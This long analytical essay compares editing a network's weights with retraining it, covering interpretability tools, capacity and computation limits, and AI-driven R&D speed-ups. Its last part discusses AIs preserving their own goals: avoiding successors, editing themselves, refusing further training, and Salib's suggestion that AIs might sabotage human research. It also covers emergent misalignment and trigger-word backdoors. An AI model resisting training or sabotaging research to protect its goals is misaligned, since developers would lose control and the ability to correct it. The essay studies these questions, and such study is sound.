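Understanding a network may be more useful for shaping its training than for replacing training. A 2026 research programme at Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the earlier work on removing memorised text, aims to use it this way. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the approach, called intentional design, as seeing what a model is about to learn from each training example and then choosing which parts to keep.

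The essay's example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would make the model better at maths and also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features, which researchers can then label. The score for a feature with direction f is

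score = average over tokens of a × (f · g),

where a is how active the feature is at a token and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's internal vector there. Suppose the pirate feature has activations of 3 and 1 at two tokens, and f · g is −0.2 and −0.4. The products are −0.6 and −0.4, so the score is −0.5. Because the gradient points in the direction that raises the loss, a negative score means that training would strengthen the feature.

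Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't stop a model from learning to talk like a pirate. If the data rewards pirate talk, the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire's main principle is therefore to avoid working against gradient descent. One of its methods uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to detect hallucinations and provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can't raise its reward just by changing its own internal vectors. Goodfire reports that this kept working through billions of tokens of training.

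Goodfire argues that its approach is consistent with Sutton's lesson because it adds computation to training, and denies wanting to write networks by hand. This seems fair, since gradient descent still finds the weights. The approach also uses information that ordinary training discards, such as an expert's explanation of which part of an answer was wrong and why.

So far, though, the methods mostly handle fairly simple behaviours and small circuits. Goodfire's long-term aim is to specify complex computations and have training reliably produce them, which would need much better interpretability tools. Features that researchers have labelled can also change meaning as training continues. Reducing hallucinations and removing an unwanted style are useful, but they don't yet show that the approach can create large new capabilities.

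### How developers made gains in 2026

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (July 2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng expected recursive self-improvement to begin with the harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and workflow. She considered it unlikely to begin with a model directly rewriting its weights. Better harnesses, she thought, would let AI systems do more of the research that goes into training new models.

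Weng also gives evidence that better software can't replace a capable model. In a 2023 experiment called STOP, a language model repeatedly rewrote a program for improving other programs. The program got better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Hebbar and colleagues, whose SIA system changes both the software and the weights, note that software changes mostly fix practical problems, such as reading answers correctly and retrying failed steps, and rarely add expert reasoning that the model lacks. This is a reason to change the weights as well, but SIA does so by training rather than by editing them directly.

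AI systems also improve the code used for training. In the early 2020s, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* found no automatically designed machine learning methods in wide use. That has changed. Phil Schmid's post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that changes programs, scores the results automatically and keeps the best. It sped up a piece of code used to train Gemini by 23%. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent in AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's similar autoresearch project adjusts the training code and starting settings of a much smaller model, but doesn't change its own weights.

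The best public evidence of how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

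METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up. This matters for Sutton's lesson because it means much of the recent gain came from using computation better, not only from having more.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a model's capability depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computation, better algorithms have to contribute three. Cotra estimates that algorithms would need to improve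 about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Since researchers also need computation for experiments, she thinks AI may be making their work about ten times as fast, though she calls this very uncertain.

None of these figures measures weight editing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. This suggests the gains came mainly from training. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell exactly which techniques were responsible.

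The comparison between training and editing was also unfair, because developers put far more money and effort into training. AI systems doing research could speed up work on interpretability and weight editing too, but editing would have to improve faster than training to overtake it, and training is also getting better with AI's help.

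## Which limits come from present tools and which are fundamental

Training does better than weight editing today, but better tools might change that. A limit is fundamental if it would remain even for an editor who understood what every weight does on every input and could predict the effect of any change without testing it. Other limits are contingent, meaning that better tools could in principle remove them.

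The imaginary editor has no special knowledge of the world outside the network, and can't enlarge the network or run it for longer. But weights are only numbers, so the editor could write down any weights that training could reach. A fundamental limit on what a network of a given size can do therefore applies to retraining as well as editing. Such a limit gives retraining an advantage only if the new network is larger or has a different design.

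### How much a network can store

ROME and similar methods treat one weight matrix as a linear memory. If the matrix's input has n entries, it can return exact, freely chosen values for at most n keys, which must be linearly independent. For example, if a matrix with two input entries returns 3 for the key (1, 0) and 5 for (0, 1), it must return 8 for their sum, (1, 1). In Llama-3-8B, the matrices these methods edit have 14,336 input entries, so the outputs for 14,336 independent keys determine the output for every other key.

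A perfect editor would face this limit in any single matrix but could mostly avoid it, because a model doesn't need exact values as long as the right token gets the highest score. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) proves that by this looser standard, the number of facts a feed-forward layer can store grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. The proof assumes that the facts' vectors point in random directions, and capacity is lower when they cluster. The edited matrix alone has about 59 million weights, so the limit of 14,336 is a poor estimate of how many facts would fit.

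Total storage is a firmer limit. Suppose a network must be able to store any set of answers to K questions, each with V possible answers. There are Vᴷ such sets, and each needs different weights. A network with N weights of b bits each has only 2ᵇᴺ possible settings, so

bN ≥ K log₂V.

Storing a billion unrelated facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, takes about 10 billion bits, or at least 620 million 16-bit weights. No editing method could store them in fewer weights unless the facts had patterns that allowed a shorter description.

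In experiments, language models have stored well under 16 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies and found they stored about two bits of usable knowledge per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight.

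| What the weights hold | Bits per weight | Total for eight billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usable facts | 2 | 16 billion bits (2 GB) |
| Memorised random sequences | 3.6 | 29 billion bits (3.6 GB) |
| The weights themselves, at 16 bits each | 16 | 128 billion bits (16 GB) |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That would fit in such a model, but larger collections would not. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

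Retraining a model of the same size is subject to the same limit, but nobody knows exactly what that limit is. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of transformers, and notes that what models achieve in such measurements may be below the most their architecture allows. Training also seems to leave much of each weight's precision unused. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. A perfect editor might be able to use more of that precision, but present methods of calculating weights are less efficient than training. The best formula that Garcia and colleagues found needs about six to ten times as many weights as gradient descent to store the same facts.

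Present edits are far below the ceiling of 16 billion bits. Ten thousand short facts contain about 100,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of that. But a heavily trained model may have little unused capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise their training data until they are full, then begin to replace specific details with general patterns. Adding a lot of knowledge to a full model would therefore mean losing something else.

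An editor could at least choose which information to lose, while training often wastes storage capacity. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, training on seven parts junk text to one part useful text cut the model's storage of useful facts by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, so most of this waste also comes from present training methods.

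### How much a network can compute for each token

Editing a model's weights doesn't change how much computation it does per token or how many consecutive steps it takes. Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, does roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, plus some more for attention, in 32 consecutive layers. If a task requires applying a scrambling rule a million times, each time to the previous result, and the rule has no shortcut, no choice of weights would let the model finish before it writes the next token.

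Computer scientists make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates, which may include majority gates that check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that a TC⁰ circuit can compute a single pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the transformer's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

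*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), an early source of this result, links it to transformers doing most of their computation in parallel, which makes them practical to train at a huge scale but leaves few consecutive steps. Any other architecture suited to large-scale training will probably have similar limits, so retraining with a new design may not avoid them.

Some fairly simple problems, such as tracking five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, are probably outside TC⁰. The success of the hand-written circuit that follows seven objects is consistent with this, because it was tested on short series. The theorem applies as inputs keep growing, and a model with enough layers can handle any particular length.

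Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), transformers can solve every problem in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, if their reasoning can grow as a power of the input's length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that even a small increase in the number of steps allowed lets transformers solve more problems.

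Repeating layers also helps, and sometimes takes fewer steps than written reasoning. One example is finding whether a map has a route between two towns. If a block of layers has found every pair of towns connected by at most k roads, another pass through it can find every pair connected by at most 2k, by looking for a town within k roads of both. Ten repeats cover routes of up to 1,024 roads. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve this problem if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The same number of written steps, without the added depth, would leave them within TC⁰. Making the layers wider is a poor substitute, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the length.

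The limit on what a model can compute in a single pass is fundamental, but it depends on the architecture and the number of passes, so it applies equally to editing the weights and retraining them. Weights also determine how well a model uses extra passes. Repeating layers in existing models usually made them worse because the layers weren't designed for repetition, and a perfect editor could write layers that worked when repeated. It is less clear how close trained models come to the theoretical limits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating the proofs of these limits to the behaviour of real models as a central challenge.

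### What an editor has to learn from the world

Perfect knowledge of a network would let an editor predict that it will name Lyon as the capital of France, but not that this answer is wrong. If neither the network nor the editor has any information about who won yesterday's election, no calculation on the weights can supply it. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. Here it implies that

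I(world; new weights) ≤ I(world; old weights and editor's knowledge),

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. If ten candidates were equally likely to win, the editor needs log₂10, or about 3.3, bits from outside.

This limit is fundamental and applies to training too. Editing may need less data than training, because one statement of a fact is enough for an edit. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store two bits per weight, and stored only one bit per weight after 100 exposures.

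The consequences of what the editor already knows are a different case. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Under that assumption, working out the best move in a chess position adds no information, because the rules already determine it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is misleading. Its main example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength without any human games. AlphaZero's rules and learning algorithm are short, but training produced a large network full of useful structure.

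Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. A rough estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss, which is close to the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues use. By this measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An unlimited observer could simulate every cell, but a limited one can make better predictions by learning that certain shapes move and collide in regular ways, which aren't stated in the rules.

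An AI could improve at mathematics, programming or games without new observations, by working out the consequences of what it already knows and storing them in its weights. But even a perfect editor would need computation to do this. An editor who fully understood a chess network would know how to make it prefer a certain move, but would still have to work out whether the move is good. AlphaZero learned which moves are good by playing against itself, and an editor would also need to play or search.

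### Finding the weights to change

A network's weights are already in the model's file, so an editor doesn't need special access to them. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that this makes networks easier to study than living things, since researchers can observe every step and run as many experiments as their computers allow. But researchers don't understand what the weights do. The perfect editor does by definition, so the difficulty of gaining this understanding isn't fundamental under the test. It could still be a permanent obstacle if learning what the weights do took too long for any real editor.

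Much of the search is for circuits, small groups of a network's components that do particular jobs. A network with 10,000 components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, far too many to try. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case (*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, 2024; *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, 2025). Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method can solve every instance of these versions in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

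A proof that finding circuits is hard in the worst case needs only some hard instances, which can be artificial networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Networks trained on text have regularities that a search can use. Training is also intractable in the worst case, even for some networks with three neurons, yet gradient descent works well in practice, so worst-case hardness doesn't rule out practical success. This doesn't show that finding circuits is easy in typical networks. Only experiments or a different kind of proof could settle that.

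Experiments so far are encouraging in small models trained to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits behind 20 simple programming tasks. They gave each part of the network an on/off switch and used gradients to find the smallest set of parts that could do each task. The circuit that closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark has just 12 parts and nine connections.

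Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would lower the average and cause mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Predicting behavior on new inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit. But the manual analysis took about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely.

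Ordinary models are harder to split into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active pieces, each a column multiplied by a row. Their method looks for pieces such that only a few matter for any given input, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged. One piece responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. When they replaced that piece's output vector with one that favours the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

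The edit had fewer side effects across the whole dataset than LoRAs trained on ten examples, but LoRAs trained on 947 examples beat it on every measure. Bushnaq and colleagues also call their emoticon example cherry-picked. Their map of the network has gaps too. An automated search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

Other tools have similar problems. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits found by one common method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Better tools may fix this, but Goodfire accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually explain. Gao and colleagues say more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, an editor would have to work with descriptions too long for a person to use, though perhaps not too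 long for an AI.

### How much interference better design could remove

Even a perfect editor would face some interference from superposition, because the features outnumber the dimensions. For n directions in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the root-mean-square cosine similarity between pairs is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016. A change aimed at one feature would typically affect another at least 1.6% as much, before any later step filtered out the side effect.

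The keys for different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B have a similarity of about 0.04, compared with a minimum of about 0.007 for a very large number of keys with 18,944 entries each. Some of the extra overlap is probably useful, because a network should treat similar subjects in similar ways. But the difference suggests that much of the interference comes from how training arranged the keys rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

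Better methods can also keep small leaks from mattering. Hand-written circuits include gates that switch the circuits off for unrelated prompts, and editing collapse was caused by a fixable fault in the update rules. Garcia and colleagues show how much it can help to know what a network stores. They built a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward layer stored a known set of facts about books and authors. To change 10% of the facts, they trained a new feed-forward layer on the revised set and swapped it in.

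Swapping scored 0.999 on a measure that combines successful edits, paraphrases and unchanged facts, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, and perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. In a similar test on a layer whose weights came from a formula, swapping scored above 0.98 and the best existing editor scored 0.847. Developers can't yet do this in a large language model because nobody has a complete list of what one of its feed-forward layers stores.

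Extra capacity seems to reduce interference too. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that in a small model, updates from common tasks undo what the model learned from a rare task before that task appears again. A larger model keeps part of the earlier update and can build on it. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that larger models have less overlap between stored facts.

Developers could also design networks that are easier to edit. Gao and colleagues did this by forcing most weights to be zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others and a change should spread less. At the same loss, the circuits for their test tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. Widening the networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made them more capable and easier to interpret.

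However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. Even sparse models are only partly readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) found a single short description of what a weight does for only 12% to 31% of the weights.

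It might take less compute to use a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal vectors and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. The experiment changed internal vectors, not weights, but the same translation might help an editor find which weights to change.

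This work suggests that better tools could remove most of the harm that edits do now. Removing all overlap would take far more resources, because ordinary networks get some of their efficiency from using the same weights for many purposes. A fully readable version of an AI would probably have to be much larger or less capable.

### The limits side by side

Training currently does better than editing, probably because the right weights are hard to find and changing them has side effects. The fundamental limits apply to retraining as well as editing, so they can't explain the difference.

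| Limit | Type | Main evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values in one matrix | Fundamental, but avoidable | A linear memory can match only as many independent keys as its input has entries | Nothing, though facts rarely need exact values |
| Total storage at a fixed size | Fundamental, with an uncertain ceiling | The counting argument; measurements of 2 to 3.6 bits per weight | A method that stored far more per weight would raise the practical ceiling |
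| Computation in one pass | Fundamental for a given architecture | The TC⁰ result | More layers, repeated layers or written reasoning would relax it |
| Unknown facts about the world | Fundamental | The data processing inequality | Nothing, though new data can supply the facts |
| Consequences of known facts | Contingent on available computation | AlphaZero learned from rules alone | Proof that a useful class of consequences has no feasible shortcut |
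| Finding circuits | Unsettled | Worst-case proofs of hardness, but successful searches in small models | Reliable circuits in large ordinary models, or proof that typical trained networks are hard |
| Interference | Mostly contingent, with a small fundamental part | Overlaps above the geometric minimum; clean swaps in a one-layer model | Continued damage from edits to a large model that researchers fully understood |

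## What this means for an AI that would rather edit itself than train a successor

An AI that wants to become more capable while keeping its current goals could train a stronger successor, but the training might give the successor different goals. It could instead edit its own weights, which leaves most of the network unchanged but has so far produced smaller gains. Whether editing is safer depends on how the network stores its goals and whether the AI can check that they survived.

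### Why an AI might avoid training a successor

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry that a more capable AI could pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and an AI considering whether to create a more capable successor would have the same worry. Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand, since his argument assumes only that the AI acts as if it has goals.

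A successor might not share the AI's values even if it is trained on the same objective. The AI could use an exact copy, an option people lack, because its developers wrote the objective down. But Salib argues that training a network on an objective doesn't make the network adopt it. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. A successor trained with the same reward might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. The developers would call this an improvement, but the first AI would consider it a waste of metal. Salib cites a real case in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect them all, and it kept doing so in a new setting where half the keys were useless.

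To pass on its actual goals to a successor, the AI would have to find them in its own weights. Anyone can copy an objective function, but Salib notes that learned goals are scattered across billions of weights that nobody can interpret. The AI couldn't extract those goals and put them into a different network. It could copy its whole network, goals included, but the copy would be no more capable.

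Salib expects AIs to gain three abilities, from easiest to hardest: recognising this risk, improving themselves, and aligning a successor (giving it the goals its maker intends). Most people can grasp the risk, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at about human level would therefore stop improving itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off if AIs could influence it. The post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* reaches much the same conclusion.

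The AI's task may be easier than this suggests. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that an AI as capable as human researchers could start with a successor only slightly more capable than itself, perhaps using the same training methods people used. But small steps help only if errors don't build up. If each successor kept 95% of its predecessor's agreement with the original goals, about 36% would remain after twenty steps. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds a similar effect in theory. An earlier proof that agents preserve their goals assumed that they choose their actions perfectly. The paper shows that agents that choose imperfectly can drift exponentially from their original goals as they modify themselves, though a lack of knowledge alone doesn't cause this.

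### Whether an AI could edit itself instead

An edited AI is also a kind of successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. In practice, though, an AI that trains a successor from random weights has to recreate its goals, while an edit leaves most of the weights in place, so the goals may survive even if the AI doesn't know where they are in the network. Salib discusses retraining, exact copies and faster hardware, but not calculated edits.

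Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect AIs to become able to edit themselves. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they accept that today's AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. But they think a smarter AI might learn to understand and edit its weights, or design a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that digital systems can modify themselves far faster and more fundamentally than people can.

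A comprehensible design would make every later improvement easier to check, but the AI would first have to read its goals from its old weights and move them into the new design. It might also lose capability, since the most comprehensible networks so far need far more computation than ordinary ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would want to keep all its goals. It would fix whatever it saw as a flaw, possibly including some of its own drives. An AI that started with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. Precise editing tools would make such changes easier too.

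### Small updates that change behaviour broadly

A small update can change a model's behaviour on almost any topic. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, for example asserting that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching.

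Betley and colleagues report that other researchers produced the effect in 2025 with a single rank-one LoRA, an update of the same shape as a ROME edit. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using risky financial advice, but found it fragile. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the safe answers were about as short as the risky ones.

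In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), smaller updates did more harm than larger ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B after training on insecure code.

| Update | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.3% |

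Full fine-tuning moved the model's internal vectors about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 update did, but caused almost no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-1 update has too little room to build a separate circuit for insecure code, so training strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains. This pattern didn't hold in every case, since misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank in models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and training on bad medical advice caused about 22% misalignment in the 32-billion-weight model even with full fine-tuning. Still, the results show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

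All these updates came from training on harmful examples, so an edit meant to improve arithmetic might not have the same effect. A change in an arbitrary direction also seems much safer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that adding a persona signal to the internal vectors of an unmodified 14-billion-weight model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so it is only indirect evidence about whether goals would survive an edit.

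The edits that improve a model most may also be the riskiest. TinyLoRA raised maths scores by using 13 numbers to adjust strong directions that many abilities share, and such a small change with such a large effect could also alter the model's goals. Merging in another model's training could add that model's goals as well as its skills. Moving to a new architecture may weaken the effects of earlier alignment training.

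This kind of damage can be hard to repair. Nadaf tried three weight edits to remove the misaligned tendency after training, and all three failed. Blocking the persona signal during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%.

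### Checking that the goals survived

A cautious AI could edit a copy of itself, test the copy and delete it if its goals had changed. The original would have to decide whether to delete the copy, because a copy with new goals would want to keep them. Detecting a change in goals is harder than setting up this procedure.

In an online discussion of self-improvement, one commenter argued that verifying that an edit preserves an AI's values would probably be about as complex as the weights. A programmer can reason about a short program without considering all the data it handles. A neural network's weights mix program and data, so a proof about its values might have to account for every weight.

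This is a conjecture, and some edits are much easier to verify. The hand-written circuits described earlier have a gate that switches them off for unrelated prompts. The model computes exactly what it did before whenever the gate is shut, provided nothing else in the network has changed. A proof therefore only has to cover when the gate opens and what the circuit does then. But the edit can only help on prompts that open the gate. An edit meant to improve an AI's judgement in general has to act on almost every input, so it can't be verified this way.

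For broad edits, the AI would have to rely on tests, which can miss rare changes. If an edited model acts on a new goal in one situation in a million, it takes about three million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Tests can also miss changes that appear only when a prompt is worded a certain way. Some of the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code seemed unaffected until questions asked for answers formatted as Python code. Fine-tuning can also produce models that misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger word.

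Better interpretability tools could show what an edit had changed. But an AI that could read its own goals well enough to check an edit could probably check a newly trained successor the same way. Tools that made broad editing safe would therefore also make training safer, giving the AI less reason to prefer editing.

### Improvements that leave the weights alone

An AI that couldn't check its edits could still run on faster chips, use more efficient code for the same calculations, run more copies of itself or use better tools, all without changing what its network computes.

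Salib sees some risk even here, because an exact copy is a competitor if an AI's goal refers to itself, such as maximising the metal that it personally bends. He thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. The AI could reduce this risk by using copies that can't copy themselves and that shut down after one task. Salib considers faster hardware fairly safe, but an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice. A mind running much faster than the world around it might also develop new priorities.

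An AI can also rewrite its instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models repeatedly revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The same stated values, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, recurred across all six models and stayed stable in runs of up to 101 rounds. However, Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and the weights never changed.

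These methods have limits. Speed shortens only the time the AI spends thinking. If that is 80% of a project and the rest is waiting for experiments, a tenfold speedup makes the whole project about 3.6 times as fast. Extra copies work like extra attempts, so they help when a program can check the answers, but not with a problem that the model can never solve. Tools can supply facts and exact calculations, but the model still has to decide which ones to use. An AI limited to these improvements would forgo better judgement at each step and any ability that its weights and tools can't support. It might still achieve a lot, since nobody knows how much a large group of fast copies could do.

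### AIs that would train a successor anyway

KvmanThinking (2025) asked in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* how an AI could start improving itself if it had to be extremely capable already to avoid changing its goals. The reader faul_sname replied that the first AIs to improve themselves might be those that don't care about keeping their goals. If 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a stronger successor, the remaining one builds it, either because it doesn't care about the successor's goals or because it wrongly believes they match its own.

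KvmanThinking objected that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve that goal. Other readers doubted that real systems would pursue goals so consistently. faul_sname argued, for example, that a present-day agent asked to speed up GPU code would be very unlikely to consider whether the code might later be used to train a competitor.

Salib thinks AIs could resist competitive pressure better than people do. They might reveal their plans by showing one another their code, predict the behaviour of exact copies, or be few enough to reach an agreement. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research to stop people from building stronger models. But showing code is useful only if other AIs can understand it, and Salib accepts that this may be a hard interpretability problem. For AIs whose goals are in their weights, it is the same problem that made them wary of training a successor.

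AI systems have not held back progress so far. METR estimates that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which implies that these systems already do much of the work of building their successors. This doesn't refute Salib, whose prediction concerns AIs that have their own goals and some say over whether to improve. Developers currently make that decision, so an AI that preferred to edit itself would need some way to refuse further training. It would then have to compete with rivals that had accepted further training.
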